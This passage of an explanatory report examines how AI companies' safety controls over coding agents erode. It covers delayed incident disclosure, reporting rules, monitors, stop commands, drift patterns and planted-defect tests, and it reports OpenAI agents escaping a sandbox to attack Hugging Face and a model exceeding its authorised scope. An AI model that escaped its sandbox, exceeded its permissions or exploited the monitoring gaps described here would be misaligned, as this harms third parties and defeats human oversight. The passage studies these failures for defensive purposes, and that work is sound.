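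A count of disclosed incidents would have included none of these on 30 June. By the end of September, the count for the same three months would have had at least three entries. OpenAI did not learn of the Medicare case until at least six weeks after it happened, and the Australian government heard about it after 12 weeks. Even an honest internal list of every incident OpenAI knew about would have omitted the Medicare case at the end of June.

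Anthropic's published ratings changed in the same way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rates the model's alignment risk, the risk of harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeats that rating for an earlier model, Fable 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, raises the risk to "low" because of the recent disclosures. The April breaches happened before Anthropic published the first two ratings. The later rating was more accurate because Anthropic's staff and readers had learned about earlier events, so the first two ratings are not evidence that the models were safer in June.

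Delays also create false trends. Suppose a developer has four incidents every month. It finds one of them in the same month and one more in each of the next three months. At the end of June, its records show:

| Month | Incidents that happened | Incidents found by 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 4 |
| April | 4 | 3 |
| May | 4 | 2 |
| June | 4 | 1 |

The records appear to show steady improvement, although nothing has changed. If they had shown four incidents every month, the true number would have risen from four in March to 16 in June. A developer that knows how long detection usually takes can correct for the delay by multiplying June's count by four. The correction fails if detection is getting slower, which is one of the changes a safety manager most needs to notice.

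A rise in disclosures between July and September is weak evidence that models were behaving worse. Developers had good reason to search their old records after the Hugging Face attack, and some of the disclosures in those months may have come from looking harder. Readers could judge this better if developers reported when each incident happened, when they found it and when they disclosed it.

### Public databases and reporting duties

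Public databases collect incidents from many companies. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on press reports that people submit and editors review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both help people learn what kinds of harm have occurred and find earlier cases similar to a new one. They are poor measures of how often incidents happen, because journalists do not hear about most internal events and their interest in AI changes over time. The databases also do not record how much AI is used, which is needed to calculate a rate. If recorded incidents double while use of AI triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third.

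Two sets of rules require developers to report directly to authorities. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents.

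The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), only if this leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model counts only if the model deceives its developer to evade controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that opens confidential health insurance files would probably not be covered.

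The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

| Serious incident involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
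| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code covers more than SB 53 because it counts a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. Carlucci and colleagues find that neither set of rules defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight, so two companies could classify the same event differently. To compare companies, authorities would have to check how each one had classified its events, much as investigators had to do with the releases from BP's stack.

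Under both sets of rules, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. If either had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI's deadline would have run from August, although its agent had opened the files on 18 June. A developer that lets its monitoring weaken will discover fewer incidents, and later, but it can still file every report on time.

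## AI developers seen as control structures

A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident helps only if somebody at the company is looking for incidents and can act on them. Carlucci and colleagues examined public documents for evidence of who does this. They applied three systems-safety methods to an AI company whose engineers use its own coding agent, and looked for weaknesses in the control structure around the model.

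### A company and its coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues invented the company, drawing on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on system cards and risk reports, and on American and European rules. They gave it most of the safeguards these documents describe, although a real company may not have them all.

An engineer gives the agent a task. The agent reads the company's code, writes changes and runs commands in a restricted environment. A person has to approve any command not on a permitted list. The engineer then submits the finished change with the agent's explanation. A second AI model reviews the change, automated tests check any parts that affect security, and a human reviewer decides whether to add it to the company's shared code.

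An AI monitor reads the records of the agent's sessions, including its chain of thought. A filter discards most of the monitor's flags and summarises the rest. A small team reads a few dozen summaries a week and passes anything serious to the people who handle incidents. Carlucci and colleagues took these details from different companies. OpenAI reported that its monitor covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. Anthropic reported reading roughly 30 summaries a week.

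Carlucci and colleagues are most concerned with the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They define this as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm. Because of the time limit, the definition covers a loss of control that lasts only an afternoon as well as a permanent takeover by machines.

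They chose not to estimate probabilities because nobody has an established way to break such a loss into steps, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are still immature. They did not rank their findings for the same reasons.

### Controls without a named owner

The first method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), treats a description of how an organisation intends to run a system as an engineering design. For every control, analysts ask who carries it out, what it acts on and how that person or program learns the result. Carlucci and colleagues recorded 21 control relationships and about 50 "completeness and consistency items", points where the public description leaves something out, contradicts itself or does not show that a control is adequate.

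Developers publish a lot about monitors, sandboxes and code review. At that level, the questions were mostly about quantity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the number of changes. Developers publish much less about who is in charge, as these six relationships show:

| Control action | Named owner | Named source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy on what a model may access up to date | None | None |
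| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write the summaries that SB 53 requires | None | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute a model already in use | None | None |
| Report incidents to the regulator | None | The company's incident process |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None |
| Decide how far to scale up or restrict models and their deployment | Executive safety officer | None |

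Someone may be doing a job even if that person isn't named in a public document, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They present the gaps as things developers should disclose. The gaps may also be narrower at some companies than at the imaginary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was not among their sources, has sections on allocating responsibility for managing risk and on approving changes to the framework. But California law requires the risk assessments and incident reports, so outsiders can reasonably want to know who is responsible for them.

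Carlucci and colleagues also find that the safety officer can expand deployment by letting staff use a model before its audit is complete, but they found nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Their table weakens this finding a little, because it gives the same officer the power to restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer in the third row, where nobody is responsible for withdrawing a model already in use. The documents also do not explain how the officer would learn that an early approval was a mistake.

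An asymmetry like this could cause erosion without anyone intending it. Suppose managers grant ten temporary exceptions to the access rules each month and withdraw four. After a year the company has 72 more exceptions, although nobody decided to add that many. Reviewers might not notice, because they check each change separately. Carlucci and colleagues found the same gap behind the permitted list of commands, the sandboxes and the automated security tests. Each of these enforces a policy, but developers do not say who maintains it or tracks how far it has changed.

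### Stop commands that arrive too late

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a simpler diagram with three controllers: the safety team, the software engineer and the agent. Both the safety team and the engineer can stop a running copy of the agent. They emphasise one unsafe control action, a stop command from the safety team that arrives after the agent has produced something harmful.

Such a delay can occur even when every part works. Suppose an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful at the end of the first. If the monitor reads only finished sessions and a person reviews its flag 30 minutes later, the review comes seven and a half hours after the harmful action. If getting a manager's approval then takes two hours, the stop command comes nine and a half hours after the action. Cutting the review delay from 30 minutes to five would barely help. The company would do better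 to monitor the session as it runs, or to let the reviewer stop the agent without asking.

Stopping the agent may not end the harm, because automated systems may already have put its code into use and programs it started may keep running. Stopping it too readily can also interrupt an operation halfway and leave a system corrupted, and a false alarm can make staff less willing to obey the next command to stop.

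A language model generated about 250 scenarios like these, and after they were verified, a second copy grouped them into about 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Using a model is a reasonable way to list candidate scenarios, but it might miss the same dangers that an AI monitor does.

### Four patterns of weakening

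With FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues asked whether controls that work as designed could still become less effective through ordinary use. They found four patterns.

In *correlated control drift*, the people who set the company's policies relax several controls under the same pressure. They grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught a real problem, and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. One team's policies shape the engineer's work, the agent's permissions, the code review and the monitoring, so all four can weaken together. Growth alone can weaken controls, even if nobody cuts the safety team or changes a rule. If the team keeps reading 30 summaries a week while weekly agent sessions rise from 10,000 to 40,000, it goes from reading three summaries per 1,000 sessions to 0.75.

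In a *model swap*, the company replaces the agent overnight with a more capable one, but the company's alerts and review procedures still suit the old model. If the new model makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, the monitor may raise fewer flags, and managers could easily mistake that for an improvement.

In *codebase saturation*, the agent's code gradually becomes the standard for judging its later code. Suppose the company's software has 500 functions that all check a user's permissions, and the agent adds 50 functions a month, usually without the check. In the first month, a function without the check looks odd. After ten months, about half the functions lack it, and the agent reads them as examples when it starts its next task. The agent may also have written many of the tests.

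*Rationale-anchored review* happens because the reviewer receives the code and the agent's explanation together. If the agent calls a security check redundant, the reviewer may look for confirmation instead of asking what the check was for. More time does not necessarily solve this, because a careful reviewer has read the same explanation.

Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that any of these patterns occurs at a real company. They had only documents about how companies intend the work to happen, not the observations that FRAM calls for. They discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. To test the remaining four, researchers would need internal company records, such as the number of exceptions over time.

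Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used some of the same ideas earlier in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They analysed a single loop, in which a person controls a system that contains an AI, and left out managers and regulators. They could therefore list ways the person might misunderstand the AI, but could not have found that a company had nobody in charge of a policy.

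Their analysis is more useful for explaining why a controller might know what to do and still not do it. For example, a company may depend on an AI system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. They also recommend regular audits and formal reviews of changes to catch gradual weakening. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Mylius likewise concludes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

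### Normalisation of deviance at AI companies

Carlucci and colleagues describe controls that could drift but say little about what would push them. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the pressures on AI companies predispose them to drift towards failure, even if their staff are competent and follow every procedure. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational accidents:

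- *Production pressure* shifts the burden of proof, so that people who want to wait have to show that going ahead is unsafe.
- *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps information from those who could act on it, simply because different departments do different work.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* happens when regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

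Barkett and colleagues trace these mechanisms through *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and engineers judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was responsible for overseeing.

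The parallel with AI is closest on this last point. Developers write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether the results allow a release. Barkett and colleagues also argue that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, and that safety researchers may report a problem without the authority to delay anything.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that three disasters can show how a mechanism works but not how often it leads to disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered. This shows that normalisation of deviance can be applied widely as an idea, but the review was about studies that applied it, so it is not surprising that they found it.

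Their comparison of AI companies with the three disasters is also shaky. They say all four mechanisms were present in all three disasters, then argue that AI companies are in a worse position because these companies combine mechanisms that appeared singly in those cases. If each disaster involved all four mechanisms, AI companies are not unusual in combining them.

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". When safety researchers leave and safety policies change, the organisations could be normalising deviance, but they could also be learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues propose studying many policy revisions to tell which is happening. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is normalising deviance, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and become more permissive.

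This is a good idea, but dates alone will not show much. When some company releases a model and another discloses an incident almost every month, nearly every revision will come soon after both. Researchers would need to judge what each revision changed and whether new evidence justified it, preferably without knowing when the company made it.

### Anthropic's pledge and its later pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

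This looks like erosion because Anthropic removed a limit on its own behaviour without any component failing, and the new condition refers to competitors, as Barkett and colleagues would expect from normalisation. A defender could reply that a pledge the company was unlikely to keep gave outsiders false assurance. Less cautious developers may also take the lead if only the most cautious one pauses.

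Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave related reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These are arguments against a general pause, but the old pledge applied only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

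Anthropic has strengthened other controls since February. That month it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways around the safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October. The system helps Anthropic find weaknesses, whereas the pledge dealt with what it would do if a weakness remained. Outside feedback has improved too. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. This arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it unless a law requires it.

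In October, Anthropic also announced plans for a framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* describes a six-week delay until January, which the company will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress. Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others.

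The company evidently can still pause a release without a pledge. Amodei said that the decision was not a response to any known or suspected incident, which makes it more encouraging than a pause after an accident. But it came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company's shares rose on the news, though one day's share price is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

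A voluntary pause is a weaker constraint than a rule set in advance. Outsiders can point to a rule if Anthropic ignores it, but only Anthropic can decide whether it is satisfied with its own progress. Pausing releases also does not by itself stop employees from using the same models internally, which is where Carlucci and colleagues locate the hazards they describe.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

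Events at OpenAI in the summer and autumn provide more evidence about feedback and delay. The July dates below come from OpenAI's incident report and press coverage of it. The account of the August restart comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and that of the shelved release comes from Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The last release date comes from TecAdmin.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
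| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during an evaluation |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were likely responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| September | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
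| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra comes out |

OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim disclosed it. By then, a stop command could not have prevented the harm. The attack also affected four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

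Part of the reason may be a gap in feedback. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every task in which a model could use tools. This gap is not necessarily erosion, because monitoring may never have covered those tasks. To call it erosion, an investigator would need to show that coverage was once adequate and that exceptions or more capable models had since made it inadequate. More capable models could plausibly have had this effect, since a task that was harmless with a weaker model may be dangerous with a stronger one.

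OpenAI says that once it knew, it immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code, and that its new security standards caused great cost and delay. It also paused the training of models meant for release while it strengthened and tested its research environments and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it held back the largest run to study how models behaved and gather more evidence that they were aligned. Another reason was early signs that Astra had reached a critical level of cybersecurity skill. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite its main safety policy. So somebody at OpenAI can restrict the use of a model, even if Carlucci and colleagues could not identify who holds that power from the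 documents they used.

The September incident came within about a month of the restart. It could mean that the first repairs were inadequate, or that OpenAI had become better at noticing problems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents test its defences and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training.

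The shelved release is better evidence of working feedback, because OpenAI acted before customers had the model. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next version came out seven weeks later. In that time, OpenAI may have solved the problem or accepted a lower standard. Comparing the two versions on the same tests would help to tell which.

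The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

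The events of 2026 therefore show both erosion and working feedback. Anthropic's February revision weakened a constraint in advance, whatever one thinks of its reasons. OpenAI's pauses were real and expensive corrections, but each followed an identifiable incident or test result. Correlated drift might not produce such an event until several controls were weak, so the pauses are poor evidence that OpenAI would notice it. The test that Barkett and colleagues propose also gives mixed results. Anthropic's revision fits normalisation, while OpenAI's decision to rewrite its policy after the attack fits learning, at least until people can compare the new text with the old.

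### Society's controls and the model's own behaviour

A whole society could also lose control slowly. Barrett and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), which describes people losing power as they come to depend on AI. They also cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who contrasts a sudden takeover with a build-up of smaller threats and vulnerabilities that eventually reaches a trigger point. For example, a government might use AI to decide benefit claims, and the officials who know how to check the decisions might retire. Their successors would still have the legal power to overrule the system, but fewer of them would know when to use it. A diagram of the agency's controls would look the same. This resembles erosion inside a company, but it is harder to analyse because society has no single controller. Barrett and colleagues left such systems for later work.

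Other critics think the larger risk is the model's own behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. He disputes Amodei's view that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptable. The four patterns of Carlucci and colleagues do not address this dispute, because none of them involves an agent trying to evade its controls. Such an agent could exploit the exceptions and unread alerts that drift leaves behind, so erosion would still matter, but restoring every control might not be enough. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their framework solves the problem of giving a model the right goals, and they leave open whether it can be applied to systems far more intelligent than people. They suggest it could still be useful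 if it showed designers that a system they were considering was uncontrollable and that they should not build it.

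## How to measure whether controls still hold

Just before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, its managers were collecting 600 measurements a month. Leveson reports that none of these measurements helped NASA to predict the loss or to see that the programme was becoming riskier. Her method, published in 2015, is to identify the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and look for signs that one of them is becoming false.

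### Why general indicators have disappointed

Safety managers call an injury count a lagging indicator because it measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator can show risk rising before a loss. The chemical industry has spent decades looking for a few leading indicators that would work at any plant, such as the maintenance backlog, the number of small leaks, or surveys of employees' attitudes to safety. Leveson sees little progress and suspects that no such set exists.

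The size of a maintenance backlog alone doesn't show whether controls still hold. Suppose two plants each have 100 overdue jobs. At one plant they are mostly painting and lighting, while at the other they include a test of the only relief valve on a reactor. The second plant could reduce its backlog by doing the painting first and leaving the valve untested. To see the difference between the plants, a manager has to know which jobs a safety constraint depends on.

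Incident reports reveal only causes that have already produced an incident. Indicators drawn from a hazard analysis can reveal causes before they produce one, but Leveson finds that industry guidance mostly directs companies towards likely component failures. Companies that follow it can overlook unlikely events and slow changes in how people work.

Slow progress on general indicators does not prove that they are useless. Leveson, whose research BP partly funded, accepts that some may help and that one company could use the same safety management indicators at all its refineries. She does not test general indicators against her own.

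### From an assumption to a warning sign

Leveson took the idea from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army. Her version comes down to six steps:

1. Write down the assumptions on which the safety argument rests.
2. Ask which of them could become false during the system's life.
3. Design the equipment and the work to keep those assumptions true.
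4. Prepare for the possibility that they fail anyway.
5. Choose a sign that somebody can check.
6. Decide in advance who checks it, when, and what they do if the assumption no longer holds.

Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. A controller on the ground may be directing the same aircraft, so if the two instructions conflict, safety depends on the crew following the right one. This could easily go wrong because the controller cannot see what TCAS has told the crew. The designers therefore wanted the co-pilot to report the TCAS instruction by radio, and airlines to train pilots to follow TCAS if the instructions still conflicted. A regulator could check an airline's training programme for this.

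In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew received conflicting instructions. That crew's airline had long failed to train its pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking. The Swiss control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had used fewer at night. An inspector could have found both problems before the collision by checking the training programme and the night rota.

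Engineers can predict some changes, and Leveson calls an expected change that should trigger a new analysis a "signpost." The designers of TCAS assumed that for 20 years there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. If traffic approaches that limit, engineers need to redo their calculations. For an AI company, a new model is an obvious signpost.

The sixth step is there because people often ignore good warnings, as Union Carbide did with its auditors' report on Bhopal. Leveson attributes this partly to "defensive avoidance", the tendency to play down information that is stressful or conflicts with other goals. A manager who agreed in March to stop work at a certain reading will find it harder to argue in June that the reading is unimportant. Leveson also suggests assigning the monitoring to people outside the project. If an accident comes as a surprise, the company should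 find out whether it lacked the right indicator, failed to check one it had, or ignored the result.

There is some evidence that the approach is practical. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used a related method at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs. Staff were already using only six of them, and the plant added 14 to its safety management system. Staff evidently found those 14 useful, but nobody yet knows whether they would warn of an accident.

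### Vulnerability instead of likelihood

No company can keep watching every assumption, so Leveson keeps those that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She calls these assumptions vulnerable and ranks them by how severe the resulting hazard would be. Many analysts instead estimate how likely each hazard is and drop the unlikely ones.

Analysts often estimate a hazard's likelihood before they have worked out what could cause it, and then never revisit the estimate. Leveson says she has helped investigate many accidents whose hazards somebody had dismissed as not credible, as Shell did at Moerdijk. Estimates are also biased, because people tend to judge an event unlikely when they cannot think of a cause. They find sudden causes easier to imagine than cumulative ones, so they are likely to underestimate erosion in particular.

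Individually unlikely problems can also add up. Suppose a safety argument rests on 50 assumptions, and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year. An analyst could reasonably call every one of those failures unlikely. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

Leveson concedes that plausibility partly stands in for likelihood. For example, she excludes a meteorite hitting an aircraft as too implausible to plan for, which is a rough judgement of probability. She argues that deciding whether something is plausible leaves less room for error than assigning it a probability such as 3.5 in 10 million.

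A more practical problem is that the list is long, because almost any assumption about human behaviour is vulnerable. When Leveson and colleagues analysed a new safety structure at NASA, they found 250 risks. Leveson replies that good design could deal with most of them without continual checks, and that the shuttle programme was already collecting more measurements than that, about 600. The comparison is not very reassuring, because those measurements did not help.

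Likelihood can still help a company decide how often to check. The company should look more often at whether hurried reviewers are reading code carefully than at a hardware limit that changes only when somebody replaces a server.

### Five checks on a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues analysed an imaginary company that lets an AI agent write changes to its shared code. The company might argue that this is safe because a person reviews every change, a monitor reads the agent's sessions, and access rules limit what the agent can reach.

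The first part of that argument assumes that reviewers catch most serious defects. This assumption could fail because the agent may write more code than people can read carefully, and because reviewers see the agent's explanation along with the code. The company can help keep the assumption true by limiting each reviewer's workload and showing the code before the explanation. In case it fails, the company can release each change to a few machines first and make sure that engineers can undo it quickly. To test the assumption, the security team plants defects every three months and measures the share that reviewers find. The company decides beforehand how it will respond to a poor result.

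The table below covers this assumption and four others. Its measures for review, alert times and exceptions are similar to ones Carlucci and colleagues suggest. The trigger values are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Measure | Trigger | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers still catch serious defects | Planted defects found, out of 50 each quarter | 34 or fewer | Head of engineering adds a second reviewer for security-related code and halves the agent's quota of changes until a retest |
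| Review capacity matches the volume of agent changes | Reviewers' available time per agent change | Under 20 minutes for two weeks running | Changes wait in a queue, and no manager may shorten the reviews |
| Alerts arrive before damage is done | Time from a staged harmful action to an effective stop | Any drill in which the simulated damage comes first | Security team withdraws the agent's permission for that kind of action |
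| Monitors are recalibrated after a model change | Share of staged harmful sessions that the monitor flags, for the old and new models | No test, or a fall of more than 10 percentage points | The old model stays in use |
| Exceptions expire | Number, age and renewals of exceptions to the access rules | One passes its end date or needs a third renewal | Software ends the access, and only the policy's named owner can restore it |

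The second row may give the earliest warning. If ten reviewers each have 15 hours a week and the agent submits 300 changes a week, they have 30 minutes for each change. At 900 changes they have ten minutes, and the company can see the drop before the next test with planted defects. Having enough time does not guarantee a good review, so the company needs both measures.

For the third row, the right limit depends on how quickly the agent can do harm. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aimed in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of the order. If each stage takes the full time, the agent keeps running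 for about an hour.

Responding within an hour would probably have been soon enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded attack with its new monitoring in place. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI already knew about this attack when it built the monitoring, so the test is weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had staged it. The monitor flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

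Even 18 minutes is far too long if an agent can delete a database in ten seconds. For harm that quick, a company needs a control that applies before the agent acts, such as requiring a person's approval. The drills should cover each type of serious harm separately, because a good average could hide the types that happen before anyone can respond.

The monitor test in the fourth row needs two sets of sessions. The company keeps one set the same from year to year, so a lower score shows that the monitor has changed. It creates the other set with the new model, which may behave or explain itself differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. OpenAI says it tests for such differences during training and before deployment.

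### Fifty planted defects

In the first row's test, a small team writes 50 defects that resemble real mistakes by the agent, such as a function that does not check a user's permissions. The defects affect only dummy data, so missing one does no harm. The team gives each one a plausible explanation, as the agent would, and mixes the changes into ordinary work over several weeks. Reviewers know that such tests happen but not which changes are planted. Afterwards the team removes every planted defect.

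If reviewers catch 40 of the 50, the best estimate of their success rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent. If they later catch 25 of 50, the interval is roughly 37 to 63 per cent. The intervals do not overlap, so the reviewers have almost certainly become worse at finding defects like these. The company could not have learned this from the number of real defects the reviewers recorded.

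Smaller declines are harder to detect. With a trigger of 34 or fewer, the chance that one test sets off the response depends on the true success rate:

| True share of defects caught | Chance of 34 or fewer out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 50% | More than 99% |

If reviewers continue to catch 80 per cent of planted defects, a quarterly test will produce a false alarm about once in eight years. If their catch rate falls to 70 per cent and stays there, the first test will probably miss the drop, but there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of four tests in a year will detect it. A company that wants a faster answer has to plant more defects or accept more false alarms.

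These figures depend on each planted defect being an independent trial. If one tired reviewer receives 20 of them, the result partly reflects that person's fatigue, so the team should spread the defects across reviewers. Planted defects may also be easier to spot than real ones. In that case, 80 per cent would overstate the share of real defects that reviewers catch, but a fall to 50 per cent would still suggest that review had weakened if the planted defects had stayed equally difficult.

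### Which failures to keep counting

A company should still count failures alongside the measures in the table:

- harmful actions by the agent
- serious defects that reached working systems
- periods when the monitor, the sandboxes or the stop command did not work
- attempts to break the rules that a control blocked.

For each one, staff should record when it happened and when they found it.

The main reason is that the list of assumptions may be incomplete. If an agent does serious damage while all five measures look normal, the company has probably overlooked an assumption, which it could not discover from the table alone. Leveson likewise wants a company to review all its indicators after an accident they did not predict.

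Some parts of the control structure also have ordinary failure rates, which reliability engineering can reasonably measure. A stop command, for example, either works or doesn't, and engineers can test it easily. By the 3/n rule, 300 successful tests would support a claim that it fails less than once in 100 attempts.

Counts are easier to interpret alongside test results. If the monitor's flags fall by half but it still catches the same share of staged harmful sessions, the agent has probably improved, at least in the ways those sessions cover. If the share it catches has also halved, the monitor's decline could explain the drop in flags, so the drop is not good evidence that the agent has improved.

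### Gaming, cost and missing history

Staff can improve most of these figures without improving safety. Engineers can renew an exception the day before it expires, so the table also counts renewals. Reviewers can learn to recognise the style of whoever writes the planted defects. The risk grows if pay depends on the result, as it did with the repair targets at Texas City. The company can have different people write the defects and keep the results out of individual reviewers' appraisals. It can also pair measures so that gaming one shows up in the other, as when reviewers log plenty of time on each change but find fewer planted defects.

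The checks take time and computing power. If each of the 50 defects takes an hour to write and half an hour to review, a quarterly test takes 75 hours of skilled work. Monitoring takes more resources. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security. Leveson argues that writing down safety assumptions adds little work because engineers already consider most of them during design. She bases this on her experience with TCAS and admits that the evidence is anecdotal.

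Nobody has enough history to know which readings come before a serious loss of control. Engineers can work out an acceptable alert time from how fast an agent could cause harm. For review quality, they largely have to use the first few tests as a baseline and watch for a fall. They should always compare new results with that baseline, not with the previous quarter, because a slow decline is easy to miss. A drop of two percentage points would not look alarming in any one quarter, but after five years it would take reviewers' scores from 80 per cent to 40. The baseline itself may also have been too low.

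A company will need to adjust its triggers as it learns, and some adjustments will loosen them. Bhopal's managers also had a reason for raising the temperature alarm. The company should therefore keep a dated record of every change to a trigger and the reason for it, and have somebody outside the project approve each change. If most of the changes over two years loosen the triggers, the company should treat that as a leading indicator of erosion.

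### Summaries for the public, full data for auditors

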